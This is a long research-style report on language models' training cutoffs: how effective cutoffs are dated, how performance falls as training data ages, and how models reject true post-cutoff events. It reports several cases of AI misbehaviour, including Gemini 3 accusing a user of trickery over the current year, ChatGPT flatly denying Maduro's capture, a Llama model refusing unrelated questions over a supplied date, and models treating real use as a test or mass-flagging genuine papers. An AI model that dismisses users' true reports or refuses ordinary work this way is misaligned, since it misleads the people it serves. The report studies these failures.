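The clearest evidence that repetition sets the effective cutoff comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The Pile contains three copies of the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and the standard Pythia models had a distinct effective cutoff in that month. Versions trained on the deduplicated Pile had an earlier and less distinct cutoff. Updating a page may therefore have little effect on a model if its training data contains many copies of the old version and only one of the new.

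Later stages of training can add newer material. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that Grok 4.6's supplemental training used data from as late as June 2026. A small amount of recent text may teach a model about a few events without updating the rest of its knowledge.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's scores, which averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. They think the initial pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, with selective updates later. But in their results, eleven models from nine companies had their first break in scores between 19 and 26 February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web archives the companies share may contain less news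 from later dates. The last break is probably the better guide to where a model's training data ends.

Refusals also make a model's data harder to date. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff, and a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95.1% of questions about events after its last break, compared with 32.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a case in which a model may have known more than it said. GPT-4o normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, in line with its October cutoff. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. It could have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

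Vendors also use the same term for different dates. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge cutoff as July 2025, when its training data ends. The comparison table in Anthropic's developer documentation gives the knowledge cutoff as February 2025, which is the model's reliable cutoff. A developer who checks only the help page would expect five more months of reliable knowledge than the company claims.

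For tests on events a model can't have seen, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. A model can still learn of events after its release if the vendor adds newer facts to its system prompt, as Anthropic reportedly did when it told Claude who had won the 2024 American election. The newest models have cutoffs in mid-2026, so either rule leaves at most a few months of events to test them on.

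## How much performance falls as the training data ages

The simplest way to find out whether a model has aged is to test it on material from successive dates. Researchers call a fall in scores on newer material temporal degradation. Scores may fall because the world or the language has changed since the model's training data ended. They can also fall because the model had memorised some of the older test material, or because the newer material is harder or has faulty answers. Studies that report a single figure for the decline often mix these causes.

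### Comparing an old model with a newer one

One way to allow for differences in difficulty is to give the same test to a model with more recent training data. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in 2021 with two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts. For each collection, they trained a "time-stratified" model on documents up to September 2017, and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other documents from 2018 and 2019. Longer or harder articles in some months affect both models, so the difference in their performance should come from the missing recent text.

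The older model's perplexity was 6.3% higher than the control's on one news collection, 7.9% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on the other news collection. The gap widened over the two test years. Its size also depends on the control. Text from 2018 and 2019 made up 6.3%, 14.5% and 34.8% of the control's training data respectively, and the gap was largest where that share was largest.

Even a 16% higher perplexity adds only about 0.15 to the loss per word, because most words are as easy to predict as before. The gap grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were new or had become at least five times as common. The older model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. It fell from 695 at a word's first appearance in an article to 76 at its second, provided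 the first was still in the model's context. A model can therefore predict a new name much better once the text has introduced it. A smaller model trained on some recent text could beat one 60% larger trained without any.

Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, found a similar decline on Twitter. They updated a model with 4.2 million new tweets every quarter and kept each version. They measured performance by pseudo-perplexity, a variant of perplexity for models that fill in blanks. Versions typically did almost 10% worse on tweets from a year later, and the early 2020 version did 13.7% worse on tweets from late 2021. Newer versions were also trained on more tweets in total, but this explains little of the difference. On tweets from early 2020, the late 2021 version's pseudo-perplexity was only about 1% lower than the early 2020 version's, but on tweets from late 2021 it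 was 13% lower.

In October 2026, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, extended this kind of comparison to more than a decade of web pages. They used three collections that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters, then tested it on all the years. If L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the cost of the mismatch is

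ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term is the control, the loss of a model trained on data from the test year. If the 2015 model had a loss of 3.3 on pages from 2020 and the 2020 model had a loss of 3.2 (invented figures), the older training data would account for a 0.1 increase in loss.

In all three collections, the loss in performance grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test data. It was also larger when a model trained on earlier pages had to predict later ones, as every model in use must, than in the reverse direction. A likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, so the later pages cover events from both years.

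Part of the drop in performance may come from how the pages were collected. Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, began to cover many more sites in 2017. The number of sites in the collections doubled or tripled that year, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply than in any other year. A model trained on pages from before 2017 would therefore do worse on later pages even if nobody had changed how they write.

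### Accuracy on questions about the news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured how often models answer correctly, which perplexity doesn't show. It used a benchmark called Daily Oracle, whose questions OpenAI models generate from each day's news, worded as if the outcome were still unknown. For example, one question is what a new Google phone will cost as of May 2024. The study used 31,510 questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024.

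Over that period, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Dai and colleagues give the declines as 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative to the starting accuracy; in percentage points, the declines are 13.9 and 6.6. Random guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false questions and 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

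Refusals exaggerate the first decline, the fall in average true-or-false accuracy between 2020 and 2024. The researchers told the models to give a definite answer and counted any refusal as wrong. Two models from the company Mistral refused often, and by 2024 they scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without those two, the decline shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 9.5.

These are the multiple-choice results for the five models with a known cutoff:

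| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 66.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 50.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 44.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 46.8% | 43.3% |

Much of the fall in the stronger models happens because they may remember the outcomes of events before the cutoff but have to predict the outcomes of later ones. Their accuracy would therefore drop after the cutoff even if their forecasting skill never changed. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of about 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it.

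GPT-3.5 is a better test of whether forecasting itself gets worse, because every question from 2022 onwards is about events after its cutoff. Between 2022 and 2024, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points on true-or-false questions and 1.3 points on multiple-choice questions. These declines are much smaller than the headline figures, although GPT-3.5 was not far above chance on true-or-false questions to begin with.

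Accuracy also fell well before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 76.9% on events in 2020 to 69.4% on events in 2023, although its training data could have covered all of them. This fits the earlier evidence that models know less about events closer to their cutoff. But the decline steepened around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training collections contain more text from before that date. Accuracy would also fall faster if the questions about later events were harder, and there was no control model to rule this out.

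The decline persisted when the models could consult news articles. The researchers gave them five articles from a keyword search, all published before the event and before a chosen date. More recent articles generally raised accuracy, but it still fell over the years. Old articles sometimes made Llama-3-8B less accurate than no articles at all. When the models received the article that contained the answer, accuracy came close to 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles.

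Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of language, as well as their knowledge of events, is out of date. If so, looking things up can't fully make up for old training data. The best evidence for this is the test in which the models were given an article containing the answer, since memory should hardly matter there. But the test had no control, so the later articles may simply have been harder to read.

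### Changes in what users ask

A model can also become outdated because people start to use it differently. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three small base models on each of 27 selections of requests and replies, which gave 81 models. GPT-4o then compared each model's replies with those of a model fine-tuned on requests like those in the test, and judged which were better.

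The researchers did this in 192 settings, where the test requests came from later months, from other groups of users or from other regions. On average, the model trained on the less suitable requests lost 73% of the comparisons. That figure says little about ageing, because most of it comes from the differences between users and regions:

| Test requests come from | Settings | Similarity to training requests | Losses | Wins |
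|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other groups of users | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other regions | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same requests scored 0.96. Losses tended to increase as requests got further from the training period. Later requests were often longer and gave more detailed instructions about format, so a model trained on the casual requests of the first months had seen few examples of what users later wanted. This is a covariate shift, since only the inputs change.

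The losses were much heavier for other groups of users than for later months, even though the other groups' requests scored as slightly more similar to the training data. The design of the comparison may be part of the reason. In the tests over time, the rival model trained on requests from the whole period up to the test month, including the months that the older model had learned from. In the other tests, the two models learned from separate groups or regions. Heavy users also often sent the same template repeatedly, so a rival trained on their requests would have seen near-copies of the test requests.

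Over about a year, old fine-tuning data reduced performance, but only modestly. The study doesn't show the effect of old pretraining data, because it used the same base models throughout.

### Models whose text ends in a fixed year

Commercial models differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of old data. Some researchers have built families of models that differ mainly in the last year of their training text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, did this for economists who want to test forecasts on past data with models that weren't trained on text about what happened next. Their 26 models have cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The researchers trained all of them to follow instructions using the same examples, after removing any that seemed to require knowledge from after 1999.

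To check for leaks, He and colleagues gave each model a list of American presidents with the years they took office and left the final president's name blank. The models named the right president in 67 of 83 cases before their cutoffs and in none of the 73 after. Their wrong answers usually repeated an earlier president. For example, the model with a 2007 cutoff gave George W. Bush as the winner of every election from 2008 to 2024.

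A model with more recent training data can do worse than an older one on a fact that both had the chance to learn. All five models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama for 2008, but the ten models with later cutoffs named Bush.

The age of the training data made much less difference on a general test of following instructions. He et al. compared their models' replies with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. The model with a 1999 cutoff won 12.6% of the comparisons, and the one with a 2024 cutoff won 16.8%. Some of this gap could be because an earlier cutoff leaves less text to train on. The test may also understate the difference between the two models, because both did poorly against such a strong opponent. Still, the gap was small for cutoffs 25 years apart, probably because many everyday requests don't depend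 on recent events.

Over a long enough gap, changes in the language itself make newer text harder to predict. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models only on Polish text published between 1800 and 1918. In matching sentences, the largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode words from after 1918 than words from the period. This means it gave each byte (roughly a letter) of the newer words a probability almost nine times lower on average. Two modern Polish models showed no such difference, and they predicted the period words less well than Kocur's model did.

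### Tasks on which old models hold up

An old model's scores may not fall at all on tasks that require little knowledge of recent events. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) tested four tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on when someone asks. They fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa, an early language model, on examples from one period and tested them on every later period. RoBERTa's scores rose in later periods for finding names in tweets and for telling positive from negative product reviews. Its scores fell for restoring capital letters and for sorting newspaper articles by section, but only the decline in sorting articles was statistically significant.

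A model's score can rise even as the model becomes outdated, if the later test data is easier. Agarwal and Nenkova's figures make it possible to separate the two effects. On newspaper sections, a model trained on the oldest examples scored 84.2 out of 100 on the next period and 78.2 on the last. A model trained on the second-to-last period scored 86.6 on the last. Both 84.2 and 86.6 come from models tested one period after their training data, so the 2.4-point difference suggests that the task had become slightly easier. The older model's score should have risen by the same amount, but it fell by 6 points, so the extra age of its training data lowered its score by 8.4 points.

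The same calculation for all four tasks gives:

| Task | Change in the old model's score | Change at equal age | Effect of extra age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | +10.3 | +12.5 | −2.2 |
| Judging product reviews | +4.0 | +9.0 | −5.0 |
| Restoring capital letters | −3.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Sorting newspaper articles | −6.0 | +2.4 | −8.4 |

Models trained on older data did worse than models trained on newer data on every task, including the two where the old model's score went up. This estimate of the effect of age is only approximate, because newer examples may also be better to learn from. For instance, Twitter raised its length limit in late 2017, so later tweets contain more names. But the results show why a stable score is weak evidence that a model needs no update. A team that watched only its own model's score on tweets would have seen it rise, without learning that retraining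 could raise it further.

Pretraining seems to protect models a lot against old training data. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model from scratch on only the oldest examples, its score for finding names fell from 21.8 to 10.1. But RoBERTa had an advantage that a deployed model lacks, because its pretraining text covered the same years as the tests and only its task examples were old. The researchers found similar trends with two older systems whose pretraining text ended before some of the tests, but they compared these on only two of the tasks.

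How much performance falls depends as much on the kind of text as on the kind of task. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a range of models predicted new text from different sources. The models' loss stayed flat on new Wikipedia articles and rose on BBC news. In a sample of passages, nearly 98% of those from Wikipedia were about the past, while 92% of those from the BBC were about recent events. On new research papers, the loss fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that scientists had begun to write more like chatbots, which would make their papers easier for models to predict.

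Even a strong recent model can show opposite trends on two tests. Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored higher on questions about more recent news, over the period from 2007 to 2020. But its scores fell for more recent scientific papers on a test that involved matching gaps in each paper with the works cited there. The possible answers include everything the paper cites, so if newer papers cite more works, they would make the test harder for any model.

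### When memorised wording explains the drop

Researchers often look for a sudden drop in accuracy at a model's cutoff as a sign that it had memorised the older test questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether such a drop appears can depend on who wrote the questions. For that study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,643 problems based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models showed no drop after their cutoffs, and their accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on the later problems, perhaps because more of the recent papers contained easy results.

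The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of similar papers, keeping the original wording. This time, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points in three of the models. Three older models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier collection. A model that has read an abstract can fill in a missing word from memory, but it has much less to recognise in a problem that takes several steps to solve.

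In a second experiment, o4-mini reworded programming problems so that the same programs still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems published after their cutoffs, but with the new wording there was no longer a clear drop. The original decline seems to have occurred mostly because the models had memorised the wording of older problems, so it does not show that their programming skills had become outdated.

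Zhang and colleagues also tried to trace OLMo-2's answers to its training data, which is public. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. For 40 papers known to be in the training data, they ranked 10,000 documents by influence. The paper behind a question was among the top three for every fill-in-the-blank question, but for only a quarter of the problems written by a language model. This supports the idea that the original wording triggers recall, though 40 papers is a small sample.

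Rewording can't remove a decline when the model simply doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, rephrasing the questions but keeping the answer options:

| Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
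| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

About two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's drop remained. Daily Oracle's questions also come from a language model, and accuracy on them still fell. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem from the question itself, but not who won last week's election. Much of the drop on news questions comes from missing knowledge, which a newer model would have. A drop at the cutoff in mathematics and programming is more likely to mean that scores before the cutoff were too high.

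### Benchmarks with outdated answers

Benchmarks also become outdated. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, includes a question about the world's most populous country and lists the answer as China, although India has since overtaken it. A model that relies on old data is marked correct on questions like this and one with newer data is marked wrong, which hides the older model's ageing and makes the newer one look worse.

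Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five widely used benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change and used a web search system to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to these questions were out of date. Across eight models, the model gave the current answer but the benchmark marked it wrong on 8% to 24% of these questions.

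The highest of these figures are doubtful. On one benchmark, Natural Questions, 24.2% of the answers were out of date, and GPT-4o-mini lost points for a correct current answer on 24.1% of the questions. It would have had to give the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed, which is unlikely for a small model. GPT-4o-mini had also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so some of its answers may have counted as correct only because they matched what it had extracted. Human checkers found that about one in ten of the search system's answers didn't match the evidence it had retrieved. Even so, models not used in the search often lost points for correct current answers on more than 10% of the questions.

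Benchmarks that supply a passage with each question can lead models to give outdated answers. BoolQ, from 2019, supplies a short one. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the benchmark's answers, by 2.7 points. With the passages, they matched the benchmark's answers more often, by 12.2 points, because many of the passages contain old information.

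A benchmark score can go out of date even if the benchmark's answers all remain correct, because the score may average results from many years. Thomas and colleagues tested how well past scores predict future ones, using 19 open models and 12 datasets. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the typical error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the prediction used a score that was 12 months old instead of one. A company choosing between models may therefore learn more from a small test on last month's requests than from a large one that covers the past decade.

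## How models treat true events they have never seen

A model may treat a true report of an event as false if the event happened after its training data ended, whether the report comes from a user or a web search. Several widely used models have done this, and some have treated the current date as a mistake or a trick.

### Why elapsed time matters

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a report should change someone's estimate. It needs a prior, which is the probability of the event before the report arrives, and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the source is to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. With probabilities written as odds,

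odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a newspaper reports that a country's president has left office, and the paper is 1,000 times as likely to print this if it is true as if it is false. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the odds before the report are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. With a prior of 1 in 100, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same report raises them to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

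Elapsed time alone can explain the difference between those two priors. If the president has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing office on any given day, the prior is 1 in 10,000 one day after the training data ends. After 100 days it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 100. A model that treats the last day of its data as yesterday will therefore give the report a 9% chance of being true when it should give 91%.

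An outdated sense of the present can also distort the likelihood ratio. If a model's estimate of the current year is 2024, a 2026 date on an article looks like a sign that the article is made up. If this cuts the model's likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 10, even the correct prior of 1 in 100 gives a posterior probability of only 9%.

More reports should help, because the likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply. Two such newspapers would raise even a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 99%. But more reports do little for a model that suspects the whole conversation is a simulation, since whoever invented one article could have invented the other.

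This calculation is a standard for judging language models' answers, but the models don't normally work through it when they answer.

### Gemini 3 and the current year

The best-known case concerns Google's Gemini 3, released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access a day early and told the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, which had pretraining data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, accused him of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* describes how it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date and accepted it only after a Google search. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its response: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

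This is a worse mistake than doubting a particular piece of news. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people then use them for a year or more. A model with data through 2024 should therefore have treated a later year as likely before Karpathy said anything.

Gemini 2.5, an earlier Google model, had done the same as Gemini 3. During a programming task in April 2025, it described dates from that year as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the user's system clock. The user posted the exchange on Google's developer forum as *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. When asked what day it was, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

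Web search didn't fully solve the problem. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could give a correct answer about current American politics while its written reasoning treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the leading language models, it treated newer ones such as GPT-5.2 as fictional. In another case, it took the 2026 date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. These examples come from one user, and the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the examples don't show how often the suspicion caused harm.

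Some models also reject dates that a developer supplies. The standard prompt format for Llama models gives a cutoff of December 2023 on one line and today's date on the next. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) put dates from 1941 and 1963 on the second line, which lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on one standard test and 20.8 on another. Some of its replies stated that the date was invalid. Without the cutoff line, the losses shrank to 7.3 and 3.1 points. It is reasonable for a model to question a date decades before its own cutoff, but not to refuse unrelated questions because of it. Four other prompt formats also include both a cutoff and a date, and the models that use them had no significant loss of accuracy.

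### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked the search service Perplexity.

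ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

ChatGPT seems not to have searched for news reports, so it probably hadn't rejected any. The version Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in the software that decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which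 may have led the system to use less computing power and rely on old data.

Not searching the web explains why a chatbot lacked the news, but not why it denied the event instead of saying that it didn't know. Text collected before September 2024 would contain no report of a capture in January 2026 whether or not the capture took place. The lack of reports is therefore not evidence either way, and it should not have changed the chatbot's estimate of how likely the capture was.

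How long the problem lasted is unclear. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after reading about Wired's test, and OpenAI had apparently already fixed the problem. But In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) describes a conversation from April in which ChatGPT still denied the capture. A single blogger's experience is weak evidence about ChatGPT in general.

### Genuine papers flagged as fabricated

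Citations allow a more systematic test, because researchers can verify whether a paper exists. Language models sometimes invent references, and academic conferences have begun to screen for these. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave models bibliographic records, some genuine and others with invented or altered details, and asked them to label each record valid, hallucinated or uncertain without looking anything up.

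The main comparison is between genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, all from major conferences on machine learning and related fields. The table gives each model's false positive rate, which is the share of genuine papers it flagged as hallucinated, leaving out those it marked uncertain. Some dates in the second column are upper limits that the researchers inferred.

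| Model | Training data ends | 2021–2023 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | By October 2024 | 70.2% | 75.9% |
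| Llama 4 Maverick | By August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Large | By mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | By June 2025 | 55.1% | 88.7% |

Eight of the twelve models flagged more than half of the genuine recent papers, so a flag from them is weak evidence that a reference is false. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the references in a realistic set of submissions are false. At that rate, about one in 40 of GPT-5.1's flags on recent papers would be correct, compared with about one in six of Claude Opus 4.7's. Wrongly flagging a genuine paper can damage reputations, since ICLR, a major conference, rejected papers in 2026 after confirming that they contained invented references.

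Training cutoffs explain a good part of the pattern. GPT-5.1 flagged 56.2% of the papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs about 11 months later, flagged 28.0% and 56.8%. But GPT-5.4 still flagged more than a quarter of the 2024 papers, which it should have been able to learn about in training. The two Gemini models have the same cutoff but very different rates, so post-training probably matters too.

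Claude's low rates could mean that it had read the papers, or that it doesn't treat unfamiliar papers as fake. To find out, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 genuine recent papers and asked for the authors and venue. Claude Opus 4.7 could recall 29% of the papers, but it accepted 84% of those it couldn't recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only half of those it couldn't recall and marked about a quarter uncertain. GPT-5.1 recalled none and flagged 92%. So Opus, at least, mostly wasn't relying on memory, although a model may have some trace of a paper without being able to name its authors.

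Even the Claude models failed on papers from 2026. In a separate set of genuine biomedical papers from that year, eight of eleven models flagged every paper, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 94.8%. In 89% of these errors, the model gave the date as its reason, for example that 2026 is in the future. On biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, Opus flagged only 12.5%, and 2% of the errors across the models cited a future date.

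The instructions may have made this worse. The standard prompt listed the benchmark's error types, one of which is a future date. A model that wrongly assumed the year was 2025 was in a sense following the prompt when it flagged later dates as errors.

Access to databases didn't necessarily help. When GPT-5.1 could look papers up, its false positive rate on the 2021–2023 papers rose from 41.1% to 47.8%, because it tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. But no single database covers every paper, and some take weeks or months to add new ones. As the chatbots did with Maduro, the model treated a missing record as evidence against something that could easily be true.

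### The effect of wording

Kim and colleagues also tried reminding the model in the prompt that its training data had a cutoff. They instructed it to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than the cutoff or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

| Model | Recent papers flagged, standard prompt | With reminder | "Uncertain" on recent records, with reminder | "Uncertain" on older records, with reminder |
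|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The two zeros are weak evidence of improvement, because both models avoided flagging genuine papers largely by withholding verdicts. Qwen3-235B stopped judging almost all records, old or new. GPT-5.1 stopped judging almost all recent records and about half of the older ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more uncertain about new records while still judging most of the old ones, but someone would still have to check half of the new ones by hand.

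The reminder had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though in tests by Pęzik and colleagues the model declined 99% of questions about events after its last detected cutoff. That was the highest rate of any model tested, while Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%. A model may therefore decline questions about recent events and still reject true statements about them.

Rewording the prompt also changed the false positive rates for older papers. In a sample from 2021 to 2023, a shorter prompt lowered GPT-5.1's rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. Encouraging the models to express uncertainty lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 89.9% to 60.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

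The share of papers a model flags can also change while the prompt and the model's name stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the 2021–2023 papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the online service behind the name.

### Later claims and later news

Models are also worse at fact-checking general claims when the events are recent, though it is harder here to tell disbelief from ignorance. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had seven models label claims from fact-checking websites and earlier test collections as true, false or unknown. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. F1 combines how many true and false claims a model identifies with how often its verdicts are right.

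GPT-4o's verdicts on the later claims had essentially no correlation with the truth (−0.02, compared with 0.41 on the earlier ones). It became more cautious, answering "unknown" for 29% of the later claims, up from 7.5%, but not cautious enough. All seven models did worse on the later claims, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell the least, from 72.91% to 64.36%.

An F1 score doesn't show whether GPT-4o rejected true events, accepted false rumours, or both. The later claims may also have been harder, because the earlier test collections contain many general-knowledge questions, while the fact-checking sites mostly cover rumours and events.

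Web search raised GPT-4o's overall score from 64.50% to 83.83% and corrected 52.56% of its errors. To save money, Yang and colleagues repeated only the questions the model had got wrong the first time, so the higher score doesn't account for any errors that searching might have introduced.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, November 2026) measures disbelief more directly and uses much newer models. Zhang and Stadie showed four models short news passages, one at a time, along with the date, and asked whether each was fabricated. Some passages were genuine news from 2026, and the researchers had invented the others. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 19.9% of the genuine passages, GPT-5.6 flagged 41.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68.1%.

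The problem therefore persists in models newer than those of 2025, and telling a model the date doesn't remove it. A good result on one task doesn't carry over to another either, since an earlier Claude Sonnet was among the least suspicious models on citations. The question may account for some of the 46%, because asking whether something is fake encourages suspicion, and Zhang and Stadie didn't test older news for comparison. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

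### Reasons for scepticism

Models can't simply accept whatever a user tells them, because some surprising claims are false. U.S. forces did capture Nicolás Maduro, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that widely shared pictures of him under guard at an airfield were fake. PolitiFact found signs of AI generation, such as disappearing objects and inaccurate flags, in clips of people supposedly celebrating in Venezuela.

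The strength of the evidence should determine whether a model accepts a claim about an event it has never seen. A startling claim from an unknown user, with no source, might have a likelihood ratio of 5. With a prior of 1 in 100, that gives a probability of about 5%, so doubt would be reasonable. Several independent news reports should be enough to overcome that doubt. A model with no relevant evidence can say that it is unable to confirm the claim without calling it false.

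Models can also fail badly by treating invented events as real. Zhang and Stadie gave models an invented article and asked for a forecast. The invented event was the main stated reason for 95% of the forecasts, and only 6% expressed doubt that it was real. So models that flag nearly half of genuine news when asked to look for fakes will rely on a fake when given a different task. Training them to be less suspicious in general would make them more likely to rely on fakes.

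The models seem to have some ability to tell genuine articles from invented ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. When they judged passages one at a time, without being told how common fabrications were, they flagged far too many as fabricated. Part of the problem therefore seems to be a poor estimate of the base rate of fabricated articles.

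### Mistaking real use for a test

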